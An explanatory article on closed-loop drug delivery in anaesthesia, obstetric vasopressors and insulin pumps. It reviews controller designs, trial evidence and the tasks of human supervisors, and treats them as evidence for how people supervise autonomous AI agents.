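# Closed-loop anaesthesia, sedation and insulin delivery as evidence about human supervision of autonomous AI

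## What is a closed-loop drug delivery system, and what does its supervisor do?

A closed-loop drug delivery system repeatedly measures something about a patient, compares the measurement with a target and adjusts the dose of a drug, without a person ordering each change. Anaesthetists use such systems to keep patients unconscious during surgery, and people with type 1 diabetes wear them to control their blood glucose. The supervisor is the person who watches the system and can step in. This may be a specialist doctor, a member of a nursing team, the patient or the patient's parent.

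AI agents (general models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as code, files or a web browser) often work under the same arrangement, in which the machine acts and a person is supposed to watch and intervene. Closed-loop drug delivery has a longer record, with randomised trials and public incident reports, so it offers some evidence of how well people supervise. How far that evidence applies to AI agents depends on what the drug delivery systems do and what they leave to the person, both of which vary considerably between systems.

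### The loop, part by part

Seger and Cannesson (2020), in *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia*, compare a closed loop to a car's cruise control. The driver sets a speed, and the car measures its actual speed and adjusts engine power according to the difference. They consider a machine automated when it changes what it does, without direct input from its user, to pursue a goal the user has set.

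Two related technologies are not closed-loop systems. Decision-support software shows the anaesthetist a warning or a recommendation, but the doctor has to adjust the drug by hand. A target-controlled infusion pump adjusts the drug itself, but it is an open-loop system. It uses a mathematical model of the body to set the infusion rate that should bring the drug to a chosen concentration in the blood. Nothing measures the actual concentration, as the anaesthetists' blog post *Closed loop control of end tidal anesthetic concentration* points out, so the pump cannot correct itself when the model fits the patient badly.

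A closed loop has five parts: a sensor, a target, a controller (the software that turns the measurement into a dose), a pump and the patient. Blood pressure during a caesarean section makes a convenient example. The spinal anaesthetic relaxes the mother's blood vessels and her pressure drops, so the anaesthetist gives a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the vessels again. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, follow the signal around this loop and find delay at nearly every step:

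- An arm cuff gives one reading a minute, and the controller knows nothing about what happens in between. A finger cuff or a catheter in an artery gives a reading with every heartbeat, though software must first filter out false values from movement or shivering.
- The calculation itself takes almost no time, less than a millisecond for the simplest controllers.
- The command then has to reach the pump, sometimes through another company's driver software. Two of the studies in the review recorded failures at this point.
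- The patient's body is the slowest part. A single injection of the vasopressor phenylephrine takes one to three minutes to act, and a change in a norepinephrine infusion takes three to five.

According to the review, the whole delay is two to four minutes with an arm cuff and 10 to 30 seconds with an arterial catheter and a more elaborate controller. The shorter figure cannot include the three to five minutes just mentioned for the drug's own effect, so it probably covers only the machine's part of the delay. A controller can respond within seconds while the patient still looks untreated for minutes, which leaves the supervisor unsure whether the machine has failed or the drug has not taken effect yet.

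Insulin delivery is slower still. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin that reports every few minutes, measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags blood glucose by several minutes. Insulin infused under the skin reaches its peak effect after roughly an hour and keeps acting for several more, and the pump cannot remove it. Meals raise glucose faster than the insulin can act, which is the main reason most automated insulin delivery is a *hybrid* closed loop, in which the user still announces meals and can order doses.

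### One controller in numbers

A controller that Warwick Ngan Kee's group in Hong Kong built for caesarean sections is simple enough to work by hand. It gives phenylephrine at a rate of

(10 − error%) × 3 mL/h, limited to between 0 and 60 mL/h,

where error% is the difference between the latest systolic pressure and the woman's own baseline, as a percentage of the baseline. For a woman with a baseline of 120 mmHg, the rule works out as follows.

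| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Error | Formula gives (mL/h) | Pump delivers (mL/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | +10% | 0 | 0 |
| 126 | +5% | 15 | 15 |
| 120 | 0% | 30 | 30 |
| 114 | −5% | 45 | 45 |
| 108 | −10% | 60 | 60 |
| 96 | −20% | 90 | 60 |

The last row shows the controller's maximum rate of 60 mL/h, which is 100 micrograms a minute at the concentration the group used. The pump gives no more than that whether the pressure is 10% low or 40% low, so the anaesthetist has to provide any further help. A separate rule stopped the infusion whenever the heart rate fell below 50 beats a minute, because phenylephrine slows the heart.

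Engineers call this a proportional controller because the dose changes in proportion to the error. A known weakness is that it can leave a small error uncorrected indefinitely. For example, if a woman needs 45 mL/h to stay at her baseline but the formula gives only 30 mL/h there, her pressure falls and the rate rises until the pressure settles a few per cent below baseline.

A PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller adds an integral term and a derivative term. The integral term adds up past errors, so the dose keeps rising until even a small shortfall is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the pressure is changing. It raises the dose when pressure is falling fast, even if the pressure is still close to target, and eases off as the pressure climbs back. If the pump is already at its limit or the sensor has dropped out, the integral term can keep accumulating error and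 then cause an overdose when normal operation resumes, unless the designer has guarded against this. The derivative term, like any rule that follows the trend, can react to noise. Felippe and colleagues describe an obstetric system whose designers added a rule that sped up or slowed injections depending on which way the pressure was moving. The typical error rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, and the reviewers suspect that the finger-cuff signal was too noisy for the extra rule.

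Delay can make even the simple formula less accurate. In *Closed-loop feedback computer-controlled phenylephrine for maintenance of blood pressure during spinal anesthesia*, Ngan Kee, Tam and colleagues (2017) randomised 214 women to the continuous infusion or to a version that injected one minute's worth of drug after each cuff reading. The infusion delivered more phenylephrine overall, which the investigators relate to the pump running at the old rate until the cuff finished measuring. The typical error was slightly lower with the injections, at 4.38% compared with 5.39%, and mothers and babies did equally well in both groups.

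Insulin controllers have to handle longer delays, and they do so in different ways. Medtronic's are derived from the PID design, while several competitors' controllers forecast glucose half an hour or an hour ahead and use the forecast to choose the dose.

### Which systems are in use

Insulin delivery is by far the largest use of closed-loop drug delivery. The main hybrid closed-loop systems in 2026 are the MiniMed 780G, Tandem's pumps with Control-IQ software, the tubeless Omnipod 5 and the CamAPS FX phone app, which works with pumps from other makers. The iLet, from Beta Bionics, leaves less to its user, who gives a rough meal size instead of counting carbohydrates and cannot order a correction dose.

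The longest-established commercial loop in operating theatres controls inhaled anaesthetic. GE's End-tidal Control measures the anaesthetic gas and oxygen at the end of each breath and adjusts the vaporiser and the flow of fresh gas to reach the levels the anaesthetist has chosen. It reached Europe in 2010 and won US approval in 2022, according to *Closed loop control of end tidal anesthetic concentration*. The anaesthetist still has to judge whether the chosen levels suit the patient, because the system controls only the concentrations in the breath.

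Closed-loop systems for intravenous anaesthesia can go further and adjust the dose according to the brain's response. Researchers have long done this with propofol, the standard intravenous sedative, using the bispectral index (BIS), a number computed from brain waves that runs from 100 in a fully awake person to 0 for a flat trace. One such system is on the market. AsisTIVA, from the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, runs on an ordinary computer connected to a patient monitor and a set of syringe pumps, and controls propofol, the painkiller remifentanil and the muscle relaxant rocuronium. *Anesthesia management using ROP-1680 AsisTIVA* (Kawanishi, Yonezawa and colleagues, 2025) gives its targets as a BIS of 45 and a train-of-four count of 1, meaning that only one of four small electrical pulses to a nerve produces a twitch. The paper also describes AsisTIVA as the only automated anaesthesia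 program to reach the market, but GE's has too. The blog post's claim that no BIS-guided loop was ever sold is also wrong, since AsisTIVA is one.

The *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022) from Japan's regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), explains the method. The software estimates how much propofol has reached the brain and plots that estimate against the BIS, which gives an S-shaped curve. Every few seconds it refits the curve to the patient's latest readings and finds the concentration that matches the target BIS. For rocuronium, it gives an initial dose, waits for the twitches to return, and then holds the estimated concentration at the level it had reached when they returned.

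Remifentanil dosing is the weak point because no sensor in the system measures pain. The software instead infers the dose of this painkiller from the balance between the two drugs at the target BIS. Hiroshima University's *全静脈麻酔支援シリンジポンプ制御ソフトウェア（AsisTIVA）とHigh Frequency Variable Index (HFVI)との関連*, the notice for a study that runs to 2030, raises the possibility that patients therefore get more painkiller than in ordinary practice. The study adds a separate pain monitor to check this. University of Fukui Hospital, where AsisTIVA originated, is studying a revised painkiller algorithm in *全静脈麻酔支援シリンジポンプ制御ソフトウェアにおける鎮痛薬投与アルゴリズム改良の探索的観察研究* (2026). Anaesthetists record routine AsisTIVA cases until the end of December 2026 and calculate afterwards what the revised algorithm would have given.

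These notices also show that AsisTIVA is in ordinary clinical use, though on a modest scale. Sales began in July 2023, according to *Development of Robotic Anesthesia System for Circulation Control* (2025), a report from AMED, Japan's medical research funding agency. Tokushima University Hospital's *全静脈麻酔支援シリンジポンプ制御ソフトウェア（AsisTIVA）を用いた全身麻酔時の麻酔薬の体内濃度の検討* (2025) gives the hospital's total as 215 patients between May 2024 and July 2025. A companion loop for blood pressure and fluids had completed a trial at four hospitals by June 2025, but Nihon Kohden had not yet applied to sell it.

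The one notable product for automated sedation of people who stay lightly conscious, as in a colonoscopy, has been Sedasys, which Johnson & Johnson withdrew in 2016. It was only partly a closed loop because clinicians chose the dose, though it could reduce or stop the propofol by itself when the patient's breathing or responses faltered.

### In the loop and on the loop

A *human-in-the-loop* system takes each action only after a person approves it, whereas a *human-on-the-loop* system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. AsisTIVA, End-tidal Control and the phenylephrine controller are all human-on-the-loop systems.

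Medical writers do not always distinguish between the terms. Felippe and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" for everything from software that only advises, through systems that wait for a clinician's confirmation, to controllers that run alone with an emergency override. They note that confirmation guards against some of the machine's errors but brings back the delay and workload that automation was meant to remove. They say clinicians usually take more than two minutes to respond to a fall in blood pressure, so a controller that recalculates every minute, or every few seconds, would spend most of its time waiting for confirmation.

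Hybrid insulin delivery combines being in the loop and being on the loop in one device. Between meals, the user is on the loop, and the pump changes the insulin rate every few minutes without needing their approval. The user is in the loop at meals, when they enter the food and the pump proposes a dose, which most systems deliver only after the user confirms it.

### The supervisor's five tasks

**Setting the target** is the supervisor's first job, and it includes checking the conditions the controller depends on. A user of the MiniMed 780G picks a glucose target of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL. An anaesthetist using AsisTIVA must decide whether the patient is suitable, since PMDA excluded pregnant patients, heart and vascular surgery, deliberate cooling during surgery and the most severely ill. The supervisor must also make sure the equipment is set up correctly. In the trial behind the Japanese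 approval, staff had swapped the remifentanil and rocuronium pumps in one case, and the investigators excluded that patient from the main analysis. When pumps are swapped, the controller can calculate both doses correctly but send each to the wrong syringe, and only a person checking the pumps would notice.

**Watching** means following the patient as well as the display. PMDA requires the anaesthetist to monitor the patient throughout automatic control. The software helps with a communication check at the start and alarms if the BIS or twitch count goes outside set limits. What the anaesthetist has to watch changes during a case. In *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, a December 2025 trial in which AsisTIVA ran the anaesthetic, the software started remifentanil and then propofol in a programmed sequence. Staff calibrated the twitch monitor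 once the patient was asleep, then rocuronium was given and the breathing tube inserted. Feedback control began only after these steps.

**Noticing failure** is hard because a failing loop can look busy and normal. Unlike a disconnected cable, a sensor that drifts slowly does not set off an alarm, and the controller will hold its incorrect reading steady. Felippe and colleagues warn in particular about software that fills a gap in the signal with the last good reading, which is harmless for a few seconds but dangerous if it continues much longer. The supervisor needs a second source of information, such as the patient's colour, a finger-prick glucose test or a pulse that does not match the displayed pressure.

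**Taking over** is the extreme case of an *override*, which is any act by which the supervisor changes or replaces what the controller would have done. Giving an extra dose is an override. A *takeover* switches automatic control off and returns the task to the person. PMDA says this requires three abilities: recognising that the automatic mode cannot manage this patient, understanding what doses the software has been giving, and switching to manual. The second is easy to neglect, but an anaesthetist who has not followed the doses will not know how much drug is already in the patient's body. Some systems also switch automatically to a *fallback mode*, a simpler, preset behaviour for when the sensor, pump or software stops working. For example, an insulin pump that loses its glucose signal typically returns to a basal rate fixed in advance, and the user has to notice that the pump is no longer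 correcting for high or low glucose.

**Handing back** gets the least attention of the five. Before automatic control resumes, the original fault has to be gone and the controller's information about the patient has to be correct. AsisTIVA lets the anaesthetist give drugs manually through the same software and pumps, which should keep its estimates of drug concentration current. But when a person with diabetes injects insulin from a pen because the pump's tubing has blocked, the pump has no record of the injection and may deliver more insulin on top of it if automatic control restarts too soon.

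### Three kinds of supervisor

The anaesthetist has the most favourable conditions for supervision. They supervise one patient, within arm's reach, for a few hours, and their only other job is the rest of that patient's anaesthetic. They have years of specialist training and do the same task by hand on other days. Japan made training a condition of AsisTIVA's approval and also had the product renamed. Nihon Kohden had proposed "Robotic Anesthesia Software", but PMDA objected that "robot" might suggest a replacement for the anaesthetist. The final name describes syringe pump software for "assisting" intravenous anaesthesia.

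An endoscopy team supervises sedation while also performing the procedure. The endoscopist is steering an instrument and watching a screen, and a nurse may be handling equipment as well as watching the patient. Sedation is lighter than general anaesthesia, but the patient has no breathing tube, and slightly too much propofol can stop the breathing within minutes. A team whose attention is divided therefore has little time to notice the problem and respond.

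Patients and parents supervise for the longest, because an insulin loop runs nearly every hour of the year. Their training takes hours or days. They also maintain the machine, changing sensors, refilling insulin and moving the infusion site every few days. The supervisor is asleep for about a third of the time the loop is running. The only link between them is then an alarm loud enough to wake someone, often a parent whose phone shows the child's readings from another room. When patients supervise their own loop, its failure can leave them unable to intervene, because low blood glucose causes confusion and, if severe enough, unconsciousness.

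## Do these systems control patients better than people do, and do the trials test the supervisor?

Closed-loop systems generally keep the variable they regulate closer to its target than people do by hand. This is fairly consistent across anaesthesia and insulin delivery, though the size of the advantage varies a lot and the benefit to patients is much less clear. The trials are poor evidence about supervision, because both groups had an attentive person.

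### Depth of anaesthesia

The most recent meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier trials) comes from Felippe's group, which also reviewed the vasopressor loops. According to Eichhorn (2026), in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, it combined 17 trials, with 1,898 patients, that compared BIS-guided loops with clinicians who adjusted the drugs by hand. The loops raised the main measure, time in range, by 17.6%. Time in range here means the share of time for which the BIS stayed within 10 points of its target. Patients on the loops also spent less time below a BIS of 40, which counts as overly deep anaesthesia, and no more time above 60, where anaesthesia may be too light.

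According to Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?*, the gain in time in range comes to about 20 minutes in a two-hour operation, and time in deep anaesthesia fell by 17.2%. Twenty minutes is about 17% of two hours, so nearly all the extra time in range seems to have replaced time that was too deep. Some of that depth may have been deliberate. Waking during surgery is an obvious disaster, while the harm from half an hour of excess depth is hard to see, so a cautious anaesthetist may prefer to go too deep. That anaesthetist will score worse than the machine on time in range while doing what they intended.

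The advantage was smaller in two multi-hospital trials of a Chinese system, CONCERT-CL. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) included only experienced anaesthetists. The BIS was between 40 and 60 for 84.1% of the time with the loop and 79.9% by hand. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* (Hua, Du and colleagues, 2024) studied 119 children aged one to six and found 79.9% with the loop and 73.6% by hand. In these children the loop reduced light anaesthesia but made no clear difference to deep anaesthesia, the reverse of the pooled result.

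In the adults, the controller changed the propofol setting about 32 times an hour and the anaesthetists about 7 times. In the children, the figures were 21 and 5. Much of the controller's advantage probably comes from making frequent changes throughout the procedure, since no anaesthetist would adjust a pump every two minutes for three hours.

The quality of the trials is a reason for caution about the exact figures. In *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann (2024) examined 32 trials covering several drugs, judged most of them to be at moderate or high risk of bias, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for most outcomes. The 17.6% figure is therefore a rough estimate, but the direction of the BIS result is probably right because it has been the same across different systems and hospitals.

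### Three drugs at once

The trial behind AsisTIVA's approval in Japan produced a larger difference. Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues (2023), in *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, randomised patients at five hospitals to automatic or manual control of all three drugs. They then measured the share of operating time for which sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation were all adequate. It was 87.2% with the loop and 65.2% by hand. PMDA's review gives the results for each component:

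| Adequately controlled | Loop | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Sedation (BIS 35 to 55) | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| Pain relief (no sudden rise in blood pressure and heart rate) | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Muscle relaxation (exactly one twitch out of four) | 90.8% | 72.3% |
| All three at once | 87.2% | 65.2% |

Most of the 22-point gap comes from muscle relaxation. Its target was strict, since either zero or two twitches counted as a failure. Nagata and colleagues consider muscle relaxation less important than sedation and pain relief, and note that not every operation needs it to be stable throughout. For sedation and pain relief together, the loop scored 96.1% and the anaesthetists 89.9%. This gap of about six points is close to the results of the two Chinese trials.

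This was formally a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the machine was no more than five percentage points worse than anaesthetists. The investigators say they chose this design because some anaesthetists may fear losing their jobs to such systems, and they did not want to add to that anxiety. They add that the results can also support a claim of superiority.

In one patient, a safety rule kept anaesthesia deeper than the target. The software would not let the propofol concentration fall below a set minimum, to prevent the patient from waking up. This patient needed less than the minimum, so the pump kept giving propofol even though the BIS showed that anaesthesia was already too deep.

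### Whether patients are better off

Time in range measures the controller's performance more directly than it measures the benefit to the patient. In the 2026 meta-analysis, clinicians removed the breathing tube an average of 1.7 minutes sooner after closed-loop anaesthesia, a small gain in recovery time. *Hemodynamic stability of closed loop anesthesia systems*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies, reports similarly modest gains for the circulation. Closed loops kept heart rate under control 90.9% of the time, compared with 86.6% for manual control, and blood pressure 88.2% of the time, compared with 85.1%.

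The Japanese investigators recorded adverse events in 90% of the loop group and 100% of the manual group, a statistically significant difference. The most common event was pain from the operation itself, which 48 patients in the loop group and 55 in the manual group reported. Those pain reports account for the whole difference, so the result is weak evidence that the loop made anaesthesia safer.

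*Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues, 2020) reports a Brussels trial designed to find a lasting benefit. The investigators randomised 90 patients aged 60 or over to either manual care or three separate controllers used together. One controller gave propofol and remifentanil according to the BIS, another gave fluids, and the third adjusted the ventilator. The investigators hoped that steadier anaesthesia would protect patients from the mental decline that some older people suffer after surgery.

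A week after the operation, the median score on a 30-point cognitive test had fallen by one point in the manual group and had not changed in the loop group (p = 0.033). A similar difference remained at three months. But when Joosten and colleagues reanalysed the data to adjust for each patient's score before surgery, the difference at one week was 0.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 1.6) and was no longer statistically significant. More specific tests of memory and mental control showed no difference. The researchers also doubt that anyone would notice a one-point change in daily life. The result justifies a larger trial but does not establish that closed-loop anaesthesia protects cognition.

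### When only one drug is automatic

A trial in burn surgery is an apparent counterexample. Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, randomised 52 adults in Lille to automatic or manual remifentanil. The BIS was on target 37% of the time in the automatic group and 43% in the manual group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Patients in both groups spent about half the time too deeply anaesthetised.

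However, the loop adjusted remifentanil, using an index of pain responses calculated from the heartbeat. Anaesthetists in both groups gave propofol by hand, so the poor BIS figures reflect their control, not the loop's. A common argument for automation, made by both Liu and colleagues and Hua and colleagues, is that it frees the anaesthetist to attend to other things. In Lille, anaesthetists who no longer had to adjust remifentanil held the BIS no better than those who did. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the trial was small and its protocol fixed the size of each propofol adjustment.

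The loop's own results were mixed. Patients in the automatic group received about 18% less remifentanil, but the pain index was in range for 46% of the time in both groups. Among the patients who had an episode of abnormal blood pressure or heart rate, 12 in the automatic group and 8 in the manual group, Hureau and colleagues report that the abnormal readings took up 4.2% of the time with the loop and 19.4% with manual control. The loop seems to have shortened the episodes without reducing the number of patients who had one.

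### Insulin

The evidence for insulin loops is stronger because there are more trials and glucose matters more directly to long-term health. In the pivotal trial of Control-IQ, investigators randomised 168 people aged 14 or over to the loop or to a sensor-augmented pump, which shows users their glucose but leaves dosing decisions to them. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, time in range rose from 61% to 71% over six months with the loop, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the control group. Users of the loop also spent less time with low glucose, and every participant completed the trial.

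Later trials have produced much the same result. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 65 randomised trials, with 3,623 participants, in which automated delivery raised time in range by 11.74%. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* (2025) pools seven trials, all of Control-IQ, and reports an increase of 11.75%.

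The gain also appears in ordinary use. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (2021) covers more than 9,000 users, whose time in range rose by over 10 percentage points within two weeks and stayed at that level for a year. The loop was active for a median of 94% of the time. The study had no control group, and it included only people who used the system for 12 consecutive months, so it left out anyone who stopped using it sooner.

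*Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* (2025) examines over 8,600 users of CamAPS FX, who could choose their own glucose target. Users with higher targets spent less time in range and less time with low glucose, and those with targets above 120 mg/dL generally fell short of the recommended 70% of time in range. People who choose a high target may differ in other ways, for example by having had more severe lows, but the pattern is still what we would expect if the supervisor's choice of target affects how well the loop performs.

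### What the comparison leaves out

None of these trials measured how much the supervisor contributes. Let P be the result with a person alone, M the result with the machine alone, and MP the result with both. The trials estimate

MP − P,

which is what the machine adds to the person. What the supervisor adds to the machine is

MP − M,

and no group in these trials received M. In the Japanese trial, MP was 87.2% and P was 65.2%, so the machine added 22 points. If AsisTIVA would have scored 87% on its own, the anaesthetist added almost nothing to this measure. If it would have scored 70%, the anaesthetist added 17 points. The trial is equally consistent with both.

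An unsupervised group would be unethical in anaesthesia, and even the Sedasys trial, in which endoscopy teams supervised the machine, did not have one. Investigators could instead keep the machine the same and vary the supervision, or introduce simulated faults and count how many the supervisor catches. A French workload trial recorded how often anaesthetists looked at their monitors, but the efficacy trials generally recorded what happened to the patient and the pump and did not measure the supervisor's attention.

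The loop groups' results also partly reflect the supervisors' work. In Brussels, anaesthetists overrode the controller's upper limit for propofol in 9 of the 45 loop patients and for remifentanil in 13, to keep the BIS in range. In Lille, anaesthetists interrupted automatic control in 9 of 26 patients to give an extra dose. The investigators were right to count these patients in the loop group, because people would use the system this way in practice. But the published averages do not show how much the supervisors contributed to the good results.

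The Japanese trial excluded the patient with the swapped pumps from its main analysis. That makes sense in a test of the dosing algorithm, but the case bore directly on supervision and would have been one of the most informative in a test of the whole arrangement, including the people who set it up.

### Unusually good supervisors, mostly healthy patients

The people supervising the systems in these trials were better prepared than most later users will be. In Brussels, three investigators expert in the systems handled every loop case, while colleagues outside the study handled the manual cases. Joosten and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the result, but say that only those three had learned to run all the controllers together. Every loop patient also had a catheter in an artery and a cardiac output monitor, which was optional in the manual group.

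In Lille, an engineer stood by during automatic anaesthesia in case the software malfunctioned. The engineer took no part in anaesthetic decisions, but few hospitals could provide a second supervisor just to watch the software.

Insulin trials select their supervisors differently. In *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* (2018), 102 people remained after screening and early withdrawals. Fifteen of them did not complete a trial period before randomisation, and the investigators withdrew one more for not following instructions. The remaining 86 all passed a competency test. Those who dropped out would probably have found the device hardest to manage, and the trial cannot show how they would have done with it.

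One insulin trial came closer to ordinary conditions. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* (2021), 36 adults used each treatment at home for 12 days without remote monitoring. Time in range was 69% with the loop and 61% without it, so the benefit did not depend on research staff watching. The loop worked 90.2% of the time, so users managed without it for more than two hours a day on average.

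The patients in the anaesthesia trials were mostly at low risk. Anaesthetists grade patients' general health before surgery on the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) scale, where class 1 is healthy, class 2 is mild disease and class 3 is severe disease. Both CONCERT-CL trials admitted only classes 1 and 2, and those classes made up 58 of the 60 loop patients in the Japanese trial and 25 of the 26 in Lille. Brussels was an exception, with 19 of 45 loop patients in class 3, but the investigators excluded anyone in class 4 or above and few of the patients were frail. Sicker patients respond to drugs less predictably, so a controller is most likely to need help with them.

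### The rule of three

No one reported a malfunction of AsisTIVA in the 60 closed-loop patients whose safety data PMDA reviewed, but 60 patients are too few to rule out a malfunction rate of several percent. Even if malfunctions affected 5% of patients on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in a group of 60.

Suppose the system malfunctions in a proportion *p* of patients, independently from one patient to the next. The chance of seeing no malfunction in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the highest rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

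(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. For 60 patients it gives 3/60, or 5% (4.9% without the approximation). A system that malfunctioned in one patient out of every 20 would still have about a 5% chance of getting through the trial with a clean record. For rarer faults, a clean record is close to certain:

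| True malfunction rate | Chance that 60 patients see none | Trouble-free patients needed to rule the rate out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 55% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.4% | 30,000 |

The limit applies only to patients like those in the trial. Only two of the loop patients were in ASA class 3. The approximation doesn't work for so few patients, but the exact formula gives a limit of 78%, so the trial provides almost no evidence about how often malfunctions occur in that class. The calculation also assumes that staff noticed and reported every malfunction, which is doubtful for faults such as a slowly drifting sensor.

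Despite the clean record, PMDA called the safety information insufficient, citing the narrow range of operations, their short duration and the small number of sicker patients. It required Nihon Kohden to collect data on adverse events and malfunctions for four years and eight months after approval.

Testing the supervisor would take far more patients, because a trial tests the supervisor only when a fault occurs. If a serious fault occurs in one operation in 1,000, investigators would need about 30,000 operations to see 30 faults. Even if the anaesthetists caught all 30, their true miss rate could be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. The 17 trials in the 2026 meta-analysis had 1,898 patients in total, and roughly half of those were not under closed-loop control. Simulating faults would avoid the need for so many patients, but people who know they are in a simulation may be more alert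 than usual.

### Rare harm in larger numbers

Insulin trials run for months instead of hours, so pooling them reveals some rare events. The most worrying is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body has too little insulin. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (2025) reports eight cases, seven of them in the loop groups, among 519 young people in six trials, and gives a rate ratio of 2.24 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42). That interval looks too narrow for eight events, so the doubling of risk is less certain than the interval suggests.

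*Efficacy and safety of hybrid closed-loop systems in children* (2026), which covers children under seven, has a similar estimate of 2.16, but its interval runs from 0.22 to 21.04, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in risk to a twentyfold increase. If loops do raise the risk, the controller may not be the cause. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) reports that investigators attributed the cases to failed infusion sets or to people not using the device as instructed. The system leaves both matters to the patient or parent.

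Routine use provides much more data. The CamAPS FX data cover more than 500,000 days of closed-loop use, or nearly 1,400 years, with 11 reported episodes of severe low blood glucose and 13 of ketoacidosis. That is roughly one of each per 100 years of use, though the true rates may be higher if some users did not report episodes.

The causes are more informative about supervision than the rates. Seven of the 11 severe lows appeared to follow excessive insulin doses that users had ordered themselves. Of the 13 cases of ketoacidosis, six occurred while the loop was not operating and four involved failed infusion sets. So most of the recorded harm came from users' own doses or from failures that users had to notice and act on. These figures cannot show whether users do more good than harm, because no one counted the emergencies that users prevented by spotting a blocked tube or a false reading.

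## Do clinicians keep watching when the machine gives the drug?

Anaesthetists look at the monitor less often when a closed loop gives the drug, but it is not known whether they are also slower to notice problems. The best direct evidence on how often they look is a French randomised trial of 36 patients having planned chest or blood vessel surgery. In half of the patients, a loop adjusted propofol and remifentanil to keep the BIS between 40 and 60. In the other half, anaesthetists aimed for the same range by adjusting a target-controlled infusion pump themselves. An independent observer counted each time the anaesthetist looked at the BIS monitor or the controller.

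With the loop, anaesthetists looked less often and made far fewer adjustments, both while putting the patient to sleep and during the operation. The BIS was in range 94% of the time with the loop and 74% when they gave the drug by hand. The result is plausible, but two of the investigators held a French patent on the loop's algorithm, so an independent repeat would be useful.

The investigators concluded that the loop frees the anaesthetist from manual work. *Closed loop control of end tidal anesthetic concentration* predicts the same benefit from GE's system and compares it to an autopilot, which does the routine flying so that the pilot can deal with anything unusual. Another reading is that the anaesthetists were supervising less. As long as the loop works, an anaesthetist who has stopped checking gets the same good BIS figures as one who is using the spare time to watch the patient.

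### Why counting looks does not settle it

An anaesthetist dosing by hand reads the BIS, changes the pump setting and looks again to see whether the change worked. When the machine makes the changes, those looks disappear, even if the anaesthetist checks for trouble as often as before. The observer counted both kinds of look together.

The count also covered only the BIS monitor and the controller, so an anaesthetist who turned from the BIS to the patient's face would get the same score as one who turned to a phone. The BIS is also less useful to watch when a loop is holding it steady, and a supervisor may learn more from the blood pressure or from how much drug the pump has been giving.

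Finally, people can look at a problem without recognising it. Suppose an anaesthetist looks at a display λ times an hour, at irregular moments, and has a chance *q* of recognising a visible fault at each look. The average time to notice the fault is then

1/(λ*q*) hours.

Someone who looks 30 times an hour and recognises the fault half the time will take four minutes on average to notice it, the same as someone who looks 15 times an hour and always recognises it. The French trial measured the rate of looking, λ, for one part of the equipment, but not the chance of recognising a fault, *q*, which can be low even for specialists. De Cassai, Negro and colleagues note in *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology* (2021) that experts with years of training also fail to see unexpected things in plain view.

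*APSF Grant Funds OR Vigilance Studies* (Loeb, 1995) describes an American study that compared looking at a monitor with noticing what it showed. During real operations, ten trainee anaesthetists pressed a button when they saw a particular number on the screen. In some cases the number was a 10 on a display with no clinical meaning, and in others it was an impossible systolic blood pressure of 444. An observer recorded how long each look at the monitor lasted.

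Trainees' response times were related to how much they watched the monitor on the meaningless display, and to how heavy they felt their workload was on the blood pressure display. Ten trainees are too few to establish much, but the second result favours the idea that the loop frees attention. If people are slow to notice an abnormal blood pressure because they are busy, a loop that takes over some of the work could help them notice it sooner, even while they look at the monitor less.

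### Does the loop reduce the work?

The French loop clearly reduced manual work, but not every system does. Innolitics' *Et Control*, a copy of the US Food and Drug Administration's summary of the evidence on GE's End-tidal Control, includes a feasibility study with 28 patients. Clinicians changed the settings an average of 26 times per case both with and without the loop, although with the loop they were choosing targets. They still rated the loop as easier in 11 of 15 cases, but only three investigators took part.

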